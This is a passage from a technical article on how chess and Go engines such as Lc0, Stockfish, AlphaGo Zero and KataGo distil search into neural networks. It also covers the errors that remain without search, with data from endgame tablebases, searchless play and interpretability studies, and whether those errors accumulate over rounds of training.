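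Anyone can then train another network on the finished games. A contributor known as jhorthos trained the J networks this way, J13 on T40's games and J48 on T60's. Haque and colleagues describe the J networks as stronger and as the ones used in tournaments. Leela Chess Zero's *What is Lc0?* says only that different sizes and training settings can sometimes make them stronger in some ways.

Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs* gives several reasons why these later networks are usually stronger. Training on existing games takes one or two weeks, so people can try many settings. They can also use the games in any order and skip the weak early periods. A network trained afterwards only has to play well, while a network in a self-play run must also produce useful training games, and these two aims can conflict.

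The most valuable product of a self-play run may be its games rather than its last network. Each game records the choices of a network with search, which are better than those of the network alone, and a new network can learn from them without going through the earlier stages. Lc0 has also used outside information in training. According to Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training* (2019), the network that won season 15 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) was an offshoot of T40 trained further with endgame tablebases for up to seven pieces. For those positions, the training used proven results instead of the engine's own play.

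### Stockfish's evaluation network

Stockfish's NNUE came from shogi programmers, and the name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed. In its simplest form, each input represents a particular piece on a particular square, and the first layer adds up a list of learned numbers, *W*, for every input that is present. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, nearly all the inputs stay the same. The engine can update the old sum *a* instead of computing it again:

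$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} - W_{\text{knight on g1}} + W_{\text{knight on f3}}$$

Only the small later layers need a full calculation. The network outputs a value but no policy, so the search has to order moves by other means.

Stockfish's August 2020 announcement describes the first training data as millions of positions with evaluations from searches of moderate depth. The network thus learned to approximate the score of such a search without running it. When Stockfish uses this network to evaluate the end of a line, it gets some of the benefit of looking further without the extra search. In 60,000 fast games against the version with hand-written evaluation, the version with the network scored 63 percent, a lead of 93 Elo. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 Elo. These matches compare the two evaluations inside the same search, but they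 don't separate the benefit of the training targets from that of using a network at all.

The developers have since changed both the targets, which now come from a Leela network, and the inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs showing which pieces are under threat, so the network no longer has to infer this from the positions of the pieces. A program could work out these threats by looking one move ahead. Stockfish 19 removed the redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. Its training also accounts for rounding, because the finished network uses rounded numbers to run faster.

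Some search results improve later evaluations without changing the network's parameters. Stockfish 18 does this with a technique called correction history. During play, it records how far its search results have differed from the network's first evaluation in positions that share some feature, such as the arrangement of pawns, and then adjusts its evaluation of other positions with that feature. If the network keeps giving White a large advantage in positions with a certain locked pawn structure, but every search finds that White can't make progress, Stockfish will start to rate such positions closer to a draw. The correction works like a small, temporary distillation, since later evaluations benefit from earlier searches while the network stays the same.

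Stockfish's developers credit correction history and other refinements with much better handling of stalemates and fortresses (defensive set-ups that a stronger side cannot break). The whole release gained up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17, but the developers don't say in the announcement how much of this came from correction history.

### How architecture changes what a network absorbs

How much a network learns from a given set of games can depend heavily on its architecture. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on a fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and then paired each with the same search. Replacing the older network with a residual one, in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives, improved play by over 600 Elo. Using one network for both policy and value, instead of two separate ones, added around another 600. The combined network predicted moves slightly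 less accurately but made better value estimates. They attributed the gain partly to faster evaluation but more to the combined training, which pushes the network towards features useful for both tasks.

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) at first used convolutional networks like AlphaZero's, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. Information about a bishop on h8 therefore takes at least seven layers to reach a1, although the bishop can move there in one turn. The project's *Transformer Progress* reports that its networks had long missed ideas involving distant squares. A transformer avoids this by letting each square draw directly on every other square, in proportions that the network calculates for each position.

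The table gives the raw policy's strength for four transformers, relative to T78, Lc0's strongest convolutional network.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Raw policy Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
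| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

BT1 matched T78 with less than half the computation. BT2 was even smaller and gained another 110 points, mostly from changes in how the network relates squares to one another. One of these changes was Lc0's smolgen component, which summarises the whole position and uses the summary to strengthen or weaken the links between squares. For example, it can weaken the links between distant squares when pawns block the centre and strengthen them again when lines open up. BT4 then roughly doubled the size of BT3.

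The developers also found a mistake inside BT4. One part of the network seemed to track which enemy pieces could move to a given square, but it treated a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is a bishop's move away. They suspect that this part checks separately whether a piece of the right type exists and whether it stands some legal kind of move away, without checking that the piece can make that kind of move. This usually works, but a search never makes the mistake because it generates moves from the actual rules.

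In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) measured what this design adds to a full engine. The paper describes BT4's architecture and renames smolgen Geometric Attention Bias. Jung (2026), in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*, relayed the team's announcement that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted it. In the test, a 191-million-parameter Chessformer played a 195-million-parameter convolutional network, both inside Lc0 with the same time on the same hardware. Each row of the table covers 2,000 games, and the search counts are rough totals for the convolutional network over a whole game.

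| Searches per game | Chessformer's lead in Elo | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 112 ± 7 | 846 | 931 | 223 |
| 320,000 | 111 ± 7 | 806 | 1,008 | 186 |
| 640,000 | 105 ± 7 | 779 | 1,031 | 190 |

The lead barely changed when thinking time quadrupled. For comparison, Monroe and colleagues cite a gain of about 46 Elo from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17, which took 14 months of development. The games began from openings chosen to be unbalanced, which produce fewer draws than normal ones, so the lead would probably be smaller from the usual starting position. Lc0 with Chessformer networks also finished ahead of Stockfish in a TCEC knockout cup and two TCEC Swiss-system tournaments.

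The advantage of over 100 Elo with search is much smaller than BT4's 270 Elo advantage in raw policy. The two figures come from different kinds of games, so the difference is only suggestive, but it would be expected if search makes up for part of what the convolutional network did not learn.

In a smaller experiment, Monroe and colleagues trained three networks of about four million parameters on the same search data, changing only the part of the architecture that represents relations between squares. The policy's accuracy on test positions was 56.6 percent with the simplest method, 57.5 percent with fixed relations based on distance and direction, and 58.5 percent with Geometric Attention Bias. Accuracy in predicting game results rose only from 88.7 to 89.0 percent. None of these figures could reach 100 percent, because self-play involves chance and many positions have several good moves.

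The large Chessformer became stronger than the network that generated its training data. That network had 100 million parameters and searched 600 positions per move, and Monroe and colleagues used only games from after its strength had levelled off. The Chessformer's advantage came partly from its greater size, so the result doesn't show that a network can overtake an equally large one just by copying its searches. In preliminary experiments, Chessformers reached virtually the same strength whether the games came from convolutional networks or from other Chessformers, which suggests that the quality of the searched moves matters more than the design of the network that produced them.

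### BT5 and the limits of a better policy

A better policy does not always make a better engine. Lc0's next large transformer, BT5, may be an example, but most of the evidence comes from forum posts. In *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (Rebel and others, 2025), a discussion on the TalkChess forum, Kolby Mcgowan says many tests show that BT5 is slower than BT4 and weaker at an equal number of searches. Mcgowan considers policy its only strength. Linai Helena Barbosa disagrees and expects a later version of BT5 to be superior in correspondence chess, where engines can search for a very long time. Barbosa cites a TCEC game, but one game is weak evidence of how the two networks compare.

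Lc0's recommendations fit Mcgowan's account. As of January 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists a version of BT4 first among its strongest networks and says the team sends this version to competitions. BT5 isn't on the list, and the page doesn't explain why.

If Mcgowan is right about BT5, a possible explanation is that a long MCTS depends more on the value estimates than on the policy. A network with a better policy but no better value estimates would then have an advantage at first and lose most of it in a long search. Mcgowan gives other reasons: BT5 never finished training, the developers reduced the size of its training steps too early, and it had already learned what it could from the available games. Unlike BT5, BT4 was also tuned further with SPSA, a method that tries small random changes to a network's parameters and moves them in the direction that gives better results.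 Comparing the two networks therefore can't separate the effect of the newer architecture from that of the extra tuning.

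## What accuracy is lost when the search is removed

The rating gap between an engine with search and the same network without it depends partly on the opponents, and it doesn't distinguish small inaccuracies from blunders. Chess endgames allow a cleaner measurement because researchers can use a tablebase to count how often the raw policy and the full engine each throw away a win or a draw.

### Endgames with known answers

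Haque and colleagues tested Lc0 this way on all the nontrivial endings with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They listed every legal position, treating mirror images as one, and kept the won and drawn positions in which a wrong move was possible. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win counted as correct.

The comparison used two networks from the T60 self-play run. The early network had been updated only 60 times since random play, while the late one was the strongest the run had produced by May 2021. Each network chose moves first by its raw policy and then with 400 MCTS simulations. The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endings, where each side has a king and the piece named.

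| Ending | Positions | Early network, raw | Early network, search | Late network, raw | Late network, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
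| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

With a pawn each, the late network's raw policy erred in 0.44 percent of positions, and search cut this to 0.009 percent. Across all six endings, the rate fell from 0.23 percent to 0.003 percent. In the three-piece endings, the late raw policy made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions, and search corrected all five. (Some error percentages elsewhere in the paper conflict with these counts.)

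In five of the six endings, the late network's raw policy made fewer mistakes than the early network did with a 400-simulation search. In the sixth, queen against rook, it made slightly more. Distillation is supposed to build accuracy into a single evaluation in this way, but the early network is a weak baseline because it was only 60 updates from random play.

Search with the late network had also improved. In positions where each side had a pawn, search removed about 91 percent of the early network's mistakes and 98 percent of the late network's. The difference in mistake rate between playing with and without search shrank from 9.2 percentage points to 0.43, but the late network still made 49 times as many mistakes without search as with it.

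Haque and colleagues also sorted won positions by how many moves the win takes. They sorted drawn positions by how many moves the opponent would need to win after the losing move that delays defeat the longest. In the queen-against-rook ending, the raw policy made mistakes even when the result was only a few moves away, while the engine with search made them only in the longer cases. The raw policy also did worse at lengths for which few positions exist. The network probably saw fewer such positions in training, but the researchers could not confirm this because they counted positions in the tablebase, not in the training games.

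Search corrects the policy most easily when the value estimate is right, as in the earlier example where it switched from a drawing queen move to a winning one. It takes much longer when the policy and the value estimate are both wrong. In one position, moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, but moving it to c3 only draws. The policy gave c3 a probability of 0.32 and each winning move about 0.28. The value estimate was also highest after c3, at 0.91 compared with 0.85 after d3. The search settled on d3 only after about 12,000 simulations.

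Search can also replace a correct choice with a wrong one if it stops too early. In another position, the policy gave a winning pawn move a slightly higher probability than a drawing king move, 0.356 to 0.348. The value estimate was higher for the king move, 0.146 to 0.105, and the engine chose that move at every search budget tested up to 1,600 simulations. The pawn move's estimated value jumped at about 2,200 simulations, when the tree had become deep enough to confirm the win, and the engine played it from 2,700 simulations onward.

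*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added Stockfish and a one percent sample of positions from some five-piece endings. The study set both engines to a rating of 2,850, the highest available for Stockfish, so either may have played below full strength. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 percent for Lc0. The comparison is harder to interpret because Stockfish's network has no policy output, and the paper does not explain how Stockfish's "raw policy" chose moves.

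Stockfish made fewer mistakes in the three-piece endings and most of the five-piece ones, while Lc0 did better in most of the four-piece ones. Lc0's combined error rate was 0.88 percent with four pieces and 1.69 percent with five. The extra piece may not fully explain the increase, because the four-piece endings were mostly balanced and the five-piece ones all had two white pieces against a single pawn. Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions in four cases where the engines' results had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the difference between them narrowed.

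Some of the mistakes engines make without search would surprise a human player. In endgames with a queen and rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87 percent of the positions Stockfish failed to win, but in only 57.5 percent of those it handled correctly.

### From one move to a whole game

An error rate below half a percent sounds negligible, but a game contains many moves. If every move has the same independent chance *ε* of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* moves is

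$$P = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The late network's raw error rate in the pawn ending is 0.44 percent per move, which gives it about a 16 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 40 moves. With search, the chance is about 0.36 percent.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the positions in a game are typical of those in the tablebase. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a position that a network misjudges often leads to similar ones. The average number of mistakes, *nε* or about 0.18 per game, is the same either way. But if mistakes cluster, they fall in fewer games, so the chance of at least one in a game is lower than 16 percent.

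The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. A tablebase includes every legal position once, even the many that no sensible game would reach. Real games include positions where no legal move is a mistake, which Haque and colleagues left out. On the other hand, a strong opponent will steer towards positions that are hard to play, and middlegames have many more pieces than these endings.

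The result is also very sensitive to the error rate. By Sadmine and colleagues' counts, Lc0's raw policy erred in 1.66 percent of positions where each side had a pawn. That is almost four times Haque and colleagues' figure, though the two studies used different network settings and different sets of positions. At the higher rate, the chance of at least one mistake over 40 moves is 49 percent. So the calculation is more useful for illustrating how errors add up than for predicting what happens in real games.

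### Searchless chess

Tablebases cover only positions with at most seven pieces, so researchers use ratings and puzzles to measure accuracy in the rest of chess. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* tested how well a single network could learn to reproduce a chess engine's evaluations. The researchers took ten million human games from the online chess site Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds searching each legal move in every position, producing 15.3 billion scores.

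"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's score from a position and a move. To play, the network scores every legal move, usually about 30, and picks the one with the highest score, without generating the opponent's replies.

The study also tested AlphaZero and Lc0's T82 network with and without search. The table shows their ratings in a common tournament and the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles they solved. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right.

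| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy's top move | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Best value estimate one move ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Lc0 T82 | Policy's top move | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Lc0 T82 | Best value estimate one move ahead | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Lc0 T82 | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
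| DeepMind's 270M transformer | Best predicted score | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Removing the 400-simulation search lowered AlphaZero's rating by 693 Elo and Lc0's by 566. Lc0's raw policy failed 11.4 percent of the puzzles, while the engine with search failed 0.4 percent. Choosing moves by the value estimates recovered part of the loss in both engines.

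The 270M transformer reached 2,895 in Lichess blitz (fast games) against people, a grandmaster-level rating, but only 2,299 against other programs. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost games where a program would play on, the two groups of players rarely meet so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder explained most of the losses to programs. In one game, the transformer took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. This pattern of many good moves and one decisive mistake is consistent with the arithmetic above.

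In the puzzle comparison, Stockfish did best at every level of difficulty, followed by Lc0, AlphaZero and the 270M transformer, which nearly matched AlphaZero with search. The transformer trailed Stockfish, its teacher, by 412 Elo points in the tournament, a gap that implies an expected score of about 9 percent against it. The paper concludes that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach" and that closing the gap might take design changes as well as larger networks.

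In one of the paper's smaller experiments, a nine-million-parameter network solved 84.0 percent of a smaller puzzle set when trained on scores from 50-millisecond searches, and 83.3 percent when trained on scores from 500-millisecond searches. The quality of the teacher's scores apparently did not limit accuracy at that size. In another experiment, making a network deeper while keeping its parameter count fixed stopped helping at around 16 layers.

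The prediction target mattered more. Given equal data, networks trained to predict values played about 250 Elo better than a network trained to predict only the best move. The researchers suspect that training on only the best move discards too much information, and that training on probabilities for all moves, as AlphaZero-type engines do, would largely close the gap.

The transformer's play also involved some search. Every forced mate had the same 100 percent score in its training data, so in a won position it could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, when its five best moves all scored above 99 percent, the researchers checked them with Stockfish and played the one Stockfish rated highest. They also added a rule to avoid some draws by repetition, because the network's input was only the current position. The Stockfish check probably saved some won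 games, but neither fix would prevent an ordinary tactical blunder.

### Lc0's reply and newer searchless networks

Lc0's developers responded to DeepMind's paper in a blog post on 21 February 2024 (Lc0, 2024). They tested their networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2,200 and 2,800, choosing moves by value estimate as DeepMind had. Their latest networks did better than DeepMind's 270M transformer. The new BT4 network solved more puzzles than the transformer even when it used only its policy, while the transformer scored every legal move. The comparison was only approximate because the developers took DeepMind's results from a chart in the paper and selected their own puzzles.

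Monroe and colleagues later ran a better-matched test, using DeepMind's published networks and almost exactly its procedure. Their 191-million-parameter Chessformer, playing its policy's top move, was rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer. Chessformer solved slightly fewer puzzles (93.5 percent versus 94.2 percent) but used 7.6 billion operations per move, compared with 427 billion for DeepMind's model. When Chessformer chose moves by value estimate, it was rated 2,466 and solved 97.2 percent of the puzzles.

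Playing by policy alone, Leela Chess Zero's older convolutional network was rated 2,096 in the same tournament, 278 points below the Chessformer. The project had reported a similar gain, 270 points, for BT4.

How strong such play is by human standards remains uncertain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that BT4 without search won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. A player 200 points stronger than that opponent would have about a one in four chance of doing the same, ignoring draws, so five games are too few to tell a master from a grandmaster. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), who fine-tuned BT4 in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to describe such play as master strength. They point out that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Blitz probably overstates their strength, because extra time helps people but not a network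 that answers in one pass.

### Long forced sequences

Forced mates provide some of the clearest evidence of what a single pass misses, because the length of the necessary calculation is known. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4's raw policy on up to 20,000 positions for each length of mate. They counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate.

| Length of mate | Solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
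|---|---|---|
| One move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Two moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Three moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Four moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| Five moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer mates require more correct moves, so the solved column would fall even if every move were equally hard. The last column roughly corrects for this. Once a player has found the first move of a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If these are about as hard as the separate mate-in-four puzzles, the network must have found the first move in about 58.0/77.2, or 75 percent, of cases. By this estimate, the first move gets much harder to find as the mate gets longer.

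Ladders in Go are longer still. A ladder begins when one player threatens to capture a stone that has a single empty point next to it. The defender extends the stone, which gives it two such points, and the attacker fills one and threatens capture again. The sequence zigzags diagonally across the board until the stones reach the edge, where the attacker captures them all, or until they meet a friendly stone and escape. A ladder that crosses most of the board can last more than 50 moves. If the attacker misjudges the ladder, the capture fails and leaves the attacker with a string of weak stones.

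Ladders are easy for a conventional program because each side has only one sensible move at each step, so the program can follow the sequence to its end. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. It may have to rely on a shortcut, such as checking whether a friendly stone lies in the ladder's path, and other stones nearby can make the shortcut wrong.

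With more training, ELF OpenGo, the Go engine built by Tian and colleagues, became far stronger than human professionals but never fully mastered ladders, so overall playing strength can hide a specific weakness in calculation. Even with the larger search budget described earlier, some mistakes remained, perhaps because MCTS divides its simulations among many lines and may not follow the important one to its end.

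### Look-ahead inside Lc0's network

Networks that answer in one pass may rely entirely on pattern recognition, or they may have learned to do some calculation internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of calculation in T82, a transformer trained on the searches of an earlier network. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that T82 solved and a weaker Lc0 network did not. They ran no search, so any calculation they found had to be happening inside the network.

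In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. To choose the knight move for the right reason, the network has to consider the later rook move. Because T82 keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square, the researchers could examine what it stored for h4.

Their first test was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed. They copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one and measured how much less the network favoured the correct move. Copying the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, it typically lowered the odds of the correct move enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. On average, even the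 most influential unrelated square had a much smaller effect.

The second test traced how information moves between squares. One component of the network often passed information from the landing square of the player's second move to the landing square of the first. When the researchers deleted only this connection, the network gave the correct move a substantially lower probability in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting the component's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. The researchers also found components that followed the movements of knights, bishops and rooks and seemed to compute what a piece would do after its future move.

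The third test used a simple program, called a probe, to read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. The probe predicted the move's destination square with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random parameters, so most of the information must have come from T82's training. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which used the same modified version of the network, that version received only the current position as input, so it could not have inferred a player's plan from earlier moves.

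Together these tests are good evidence that training on search results taught the network some calculation, but they don't show that it learned to search. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which is most of what MCTS does. They also chose positions that required look-ahead and that the network solved, so the results don't show how often it calculates in ordinary play or how many moves ahead it can calculate.

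### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

A network can also calculate correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, connected each layer of the same Lc0 network directly to its output to see which move it would have chosen if processing had stopped there. The last layer raised overall playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268 Elo, but in some puzzles an earlier layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not.

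They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The signs of look-ahead persisted but were somewhat weaker. About 87 percent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead of the winning one. In 97 percent of cases, its value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

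Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they adjusted its internal numbers late in its processing so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, though the network also failed 129 puzzles it had solved before. Caution presumably works well in most of the positions the network trained on, but it fails when a sacrifice wins by force.

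When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used to produce Lc0's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the winning move, so training on these positions would have given the network the right target. The positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied what it had learned from other positions. With enough simulations, the full engine still found the winning moves, but it needed more simulations than it would have with a policy read from the second-to-last layer.

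Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct such errors by further training. They argue that training a network to imitate a search prepares it poorly for playing without one. Visit counts only approximate the best move for a player that cannot search, and the training games contain positions reached by a stronger player than the raw policy. They therefore had BT4 play itself without search for about 2,000 training steps and adjusted it according to how its moves turned out. They used a penalty to keep it from abandoning moves that the original policy rated as promising.

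One version raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 94.9 percent and solved 81 percent of mates in four, up from 77 percent. The highest-rated version gained only about 17 Elo over the original network. That gain is probably somewhat inflated, because it was the best result from many settings.

Better puzzle solving did not reliably mean better play. A copy of the network trained on puzzles alone, as a comparison, solved 96.8 percent of the test puzzles, the highest score in the study, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo. Puzzles are designed to contain a decisive move, which most positions in a game lack.

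The winning move was the original network's second choice in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed. Further self-play could often make that move its first choice, but recovered no solution to which the original policy had given a probability below about 5 percent.

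## Whether errors build up over many rounds of training

A network never copies a search perfectly, and the next search uses the imperfect copy, so an error that is negligible in one round could become serious after a few hundred. AlphaGo Zero played its training games in batches of 25,000, so its three-day run had about 196 batches, and its 40-day run of 29 million games had about 1,160.

Search and retraining also remove old errors, so errors build up only if copying adds new ones faster. Theory doesn't settle whether this happens, but we can partly answer the question from the training records of real engines.

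### A worst-case bound

Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero's policy iteration approximate, because a network can represent the results of each round only imperfectly. For such procedures, a standard bound limits how far the policy can end up from the best possible one:

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\ \max_s\left[V^*(s)-V^{\pi_k}(s)\right] \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here π*ₖ* is the policy after *k* rounds, *V*^π(*s*) is the expected result of following policy π from position *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the best expected result any policy could achieve from there. *ε* is the largest error in the value estimate for the current policy, over all positions and rounds. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to distant results, so a win *n* moves away counts as *γⁿ*. The "lim sup" means the bound holds in the long run, once the effect of the starting policy has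 faded.

The formula comes from adding up mistakes in two stages. An engine that compares moves by their estimated values may overrate a bad move by *ε* and underrate a good one by *ε*. It can then lose up to 2*ε* on one decision, or 2*γε* because the values lie one move ahead. If it makes such a mistake on every later move too, the losses add up to 2*γε*(1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …), which equals 2*γε*/(1−*γ*). The next round starts from this weakened policy, and in the worst case an improvement step shrinks the remaining gap to the best policy only by a factor of *γ*. The gap *g* therefore satisfies

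$$g_{k+1} \le \gamma\, g_k + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

and settles no higher than the bound.

With *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.01, each round can add up to 1.98, and the bound comes to 198. But results in chess and Go run from −1 to 1, so two policies can differ by at most 2, and the bound is 99 times that. For the bound to fall below 2, the largest error would have to be below about 0.0001, and real networks are far less accurate. Lc0's value estimate of 0.91 for a drawn endgame position, described earlier, would by itself raise the bound to about 18,000. Chess and Go engines also don't normally discount results, which makes *γ* equal to 1 and the bound infinite.

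The bound is this loose because it allows for the largest error occurring everywhere, always in the most damaging direction, and ignores the benefit of searching many moves ahead. Errors could therefore accumulate in a chess engine without violating the bound, but the bound doesn't imply that they will.

### A simple model of errors passing between rounds

A cruder model is more useful for thinking about what could happen. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers in a real engine. Let *e* be the size of a network's error on some type of position, and suppose that

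$$e_{k+1} = r\,e_k + d$$

where *r* is the share of the error that survives search and retraining, and *d* is the new error that copying adds in each round. If *r* is below 1, the error settles at *d*/(1−*r*), whatever its starting size. If *r* is exactly 1, nothing ever corrects the error, and it grows by *d* every round.

The table starts from a perfect network and adds a copying error of 0.02 per round, on the scale from −1 to 1.

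| Share surviving, *r* | After 1 round | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 | keeps growing |

At *r* = 0.6, errors do almost no harm. At *r* = 0.95, the error still levels off, but at twenty times what a single round adds, which would ruin most judgements about who is winning. At *r* = 1, the error reaches its largest possible size after 100 rounds, about halfway through a run the length of AlphaGo Zero's shorter one. A search that enlarges an error would make *r* greater than 1. The same model covers the earlier example of a value target that mixes search values with game results. In that case there is no copying error, and *r* equals the weight on the search's value.

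How much of an error survives a round of training must depend heavily on the type of error. If a move loses a piece two moves later, even a short search will reveal the loss, and the next network will train on a corrected target. If the search repeats the network's misjudgement, the error survives almost whole unless game results contradict it. A misjudgement that never comes up in self-play is not corrected at all.

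An average over all errors can hide the dangerous ones. Suppose that in each round, copying adds 0.0198 of a common type of error with *r* = 0.5 and only 0.0002 of a rare type with *r* = 1. The common type settles at about 0.04 within a few rounds. The rare type then grows by about half a percent of the total error per round, which would be hard to notice in any test, but after 200 rounds it is as large as the common type and still growing.

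In this model, a stable loop can still make a good network worse, because the error approaches *d*/(1−*r*) whether it starts above or below that value. With *r* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.02, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.026 after one round and 0.036 after two, and approaches 0.05.

### What long training runs show

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout its three-day run, without the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting (losing old skills while learning new ones) that earlier research had suggested self-play might cause. Their longer run produced a network that won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version whose training began with human games. The two programs' ratings, from a separate tournament with much less thinking time, imply about 87 wins. The rating gap was therefore not an artefact of that tournament, although Master is a close relative trained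 with the same algorithm.

ELF OpenGo improved less steadily. Tian and colleagues tested networks from throughout the run against a fixed opponent, their earlier prototype. The new networks matched it after about a million training steps and won 60 percent of games by the end, after 1.5 million. But their strength varied considerably along the way, even against much weaker versions of the prototype. Developers usually expect such swings to shrink when they reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, but in this run the swings didn't shrink.

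The published network came from step 1.29 million rather than the end of the run. Tian and colleagues put it about 150 Elo above the prototype, whereas a 60 percent score implies a lead of only 70. Picking the best network from a fluctuating run will exaggerate the difference somewhat, but the gap gives an idea of how much the stopping point could matter. When they extended training to two million steps at a still lower learning rate, the network hardly improved and training became unstable. They suggest that the self-play games had become too similar, either because the network had stopped improving or because nearly identical networks were producing them.

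Individual skills also got better and worse during training. ELF OpenGo's handling of ladders tended to improve while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse after each reduction, and then recovered. In the model's terms, training repeatedly reintroduced an error that later rounds partly removed.

KataGo has the longest well-documented record. Its third major run began in December 2019 and lasted 157 training days. For the first 117 days, the developers used no outside data and made few adjustments, so this period is a cleaner test of whether errors build up than the rest of the run. KataGo's published training history gives ratings for selected networks, based on tens of thousands of games with 1,200 simulations per move. The networks grew during the run, and the table gives their size in blocks, which are groups of layers.

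| Days of self-play | Blocks | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | −1,184 |
| 1.75 | 10 | −280 |
| 7.5 | 15 | 512 |
| 15.5 | 20 | 959 |
| 27.5 | 20 | 1,176 |
| 38.5 | 20 | 1,293 |
| 47 | 40 | 1,406 |
| 64.5 | 40 | 1,510 |
| 78 | 40 | 1,554 |
| 96 | 40 | 1,613 |
| 117 | 40 | 1,687 |

The total gain of 2,871 Elo reflects both more rounds of training and larger networks. Comparing networks of the same size mostly separates the two effects. The 20-block network gained 334 Elo between days 15.5 and 38.5, while it was still producing self-play games. The 40-block network gained 281 between days 47 and 117. Progress slowed from about 15 Elo a day to 4, but none of these ratings was lower than the one before. A 20-block network that kept training after larger ones had taken over self-play also rose, from 1,346 to 1,529, which suggests that the games were still becoming more useful for training.

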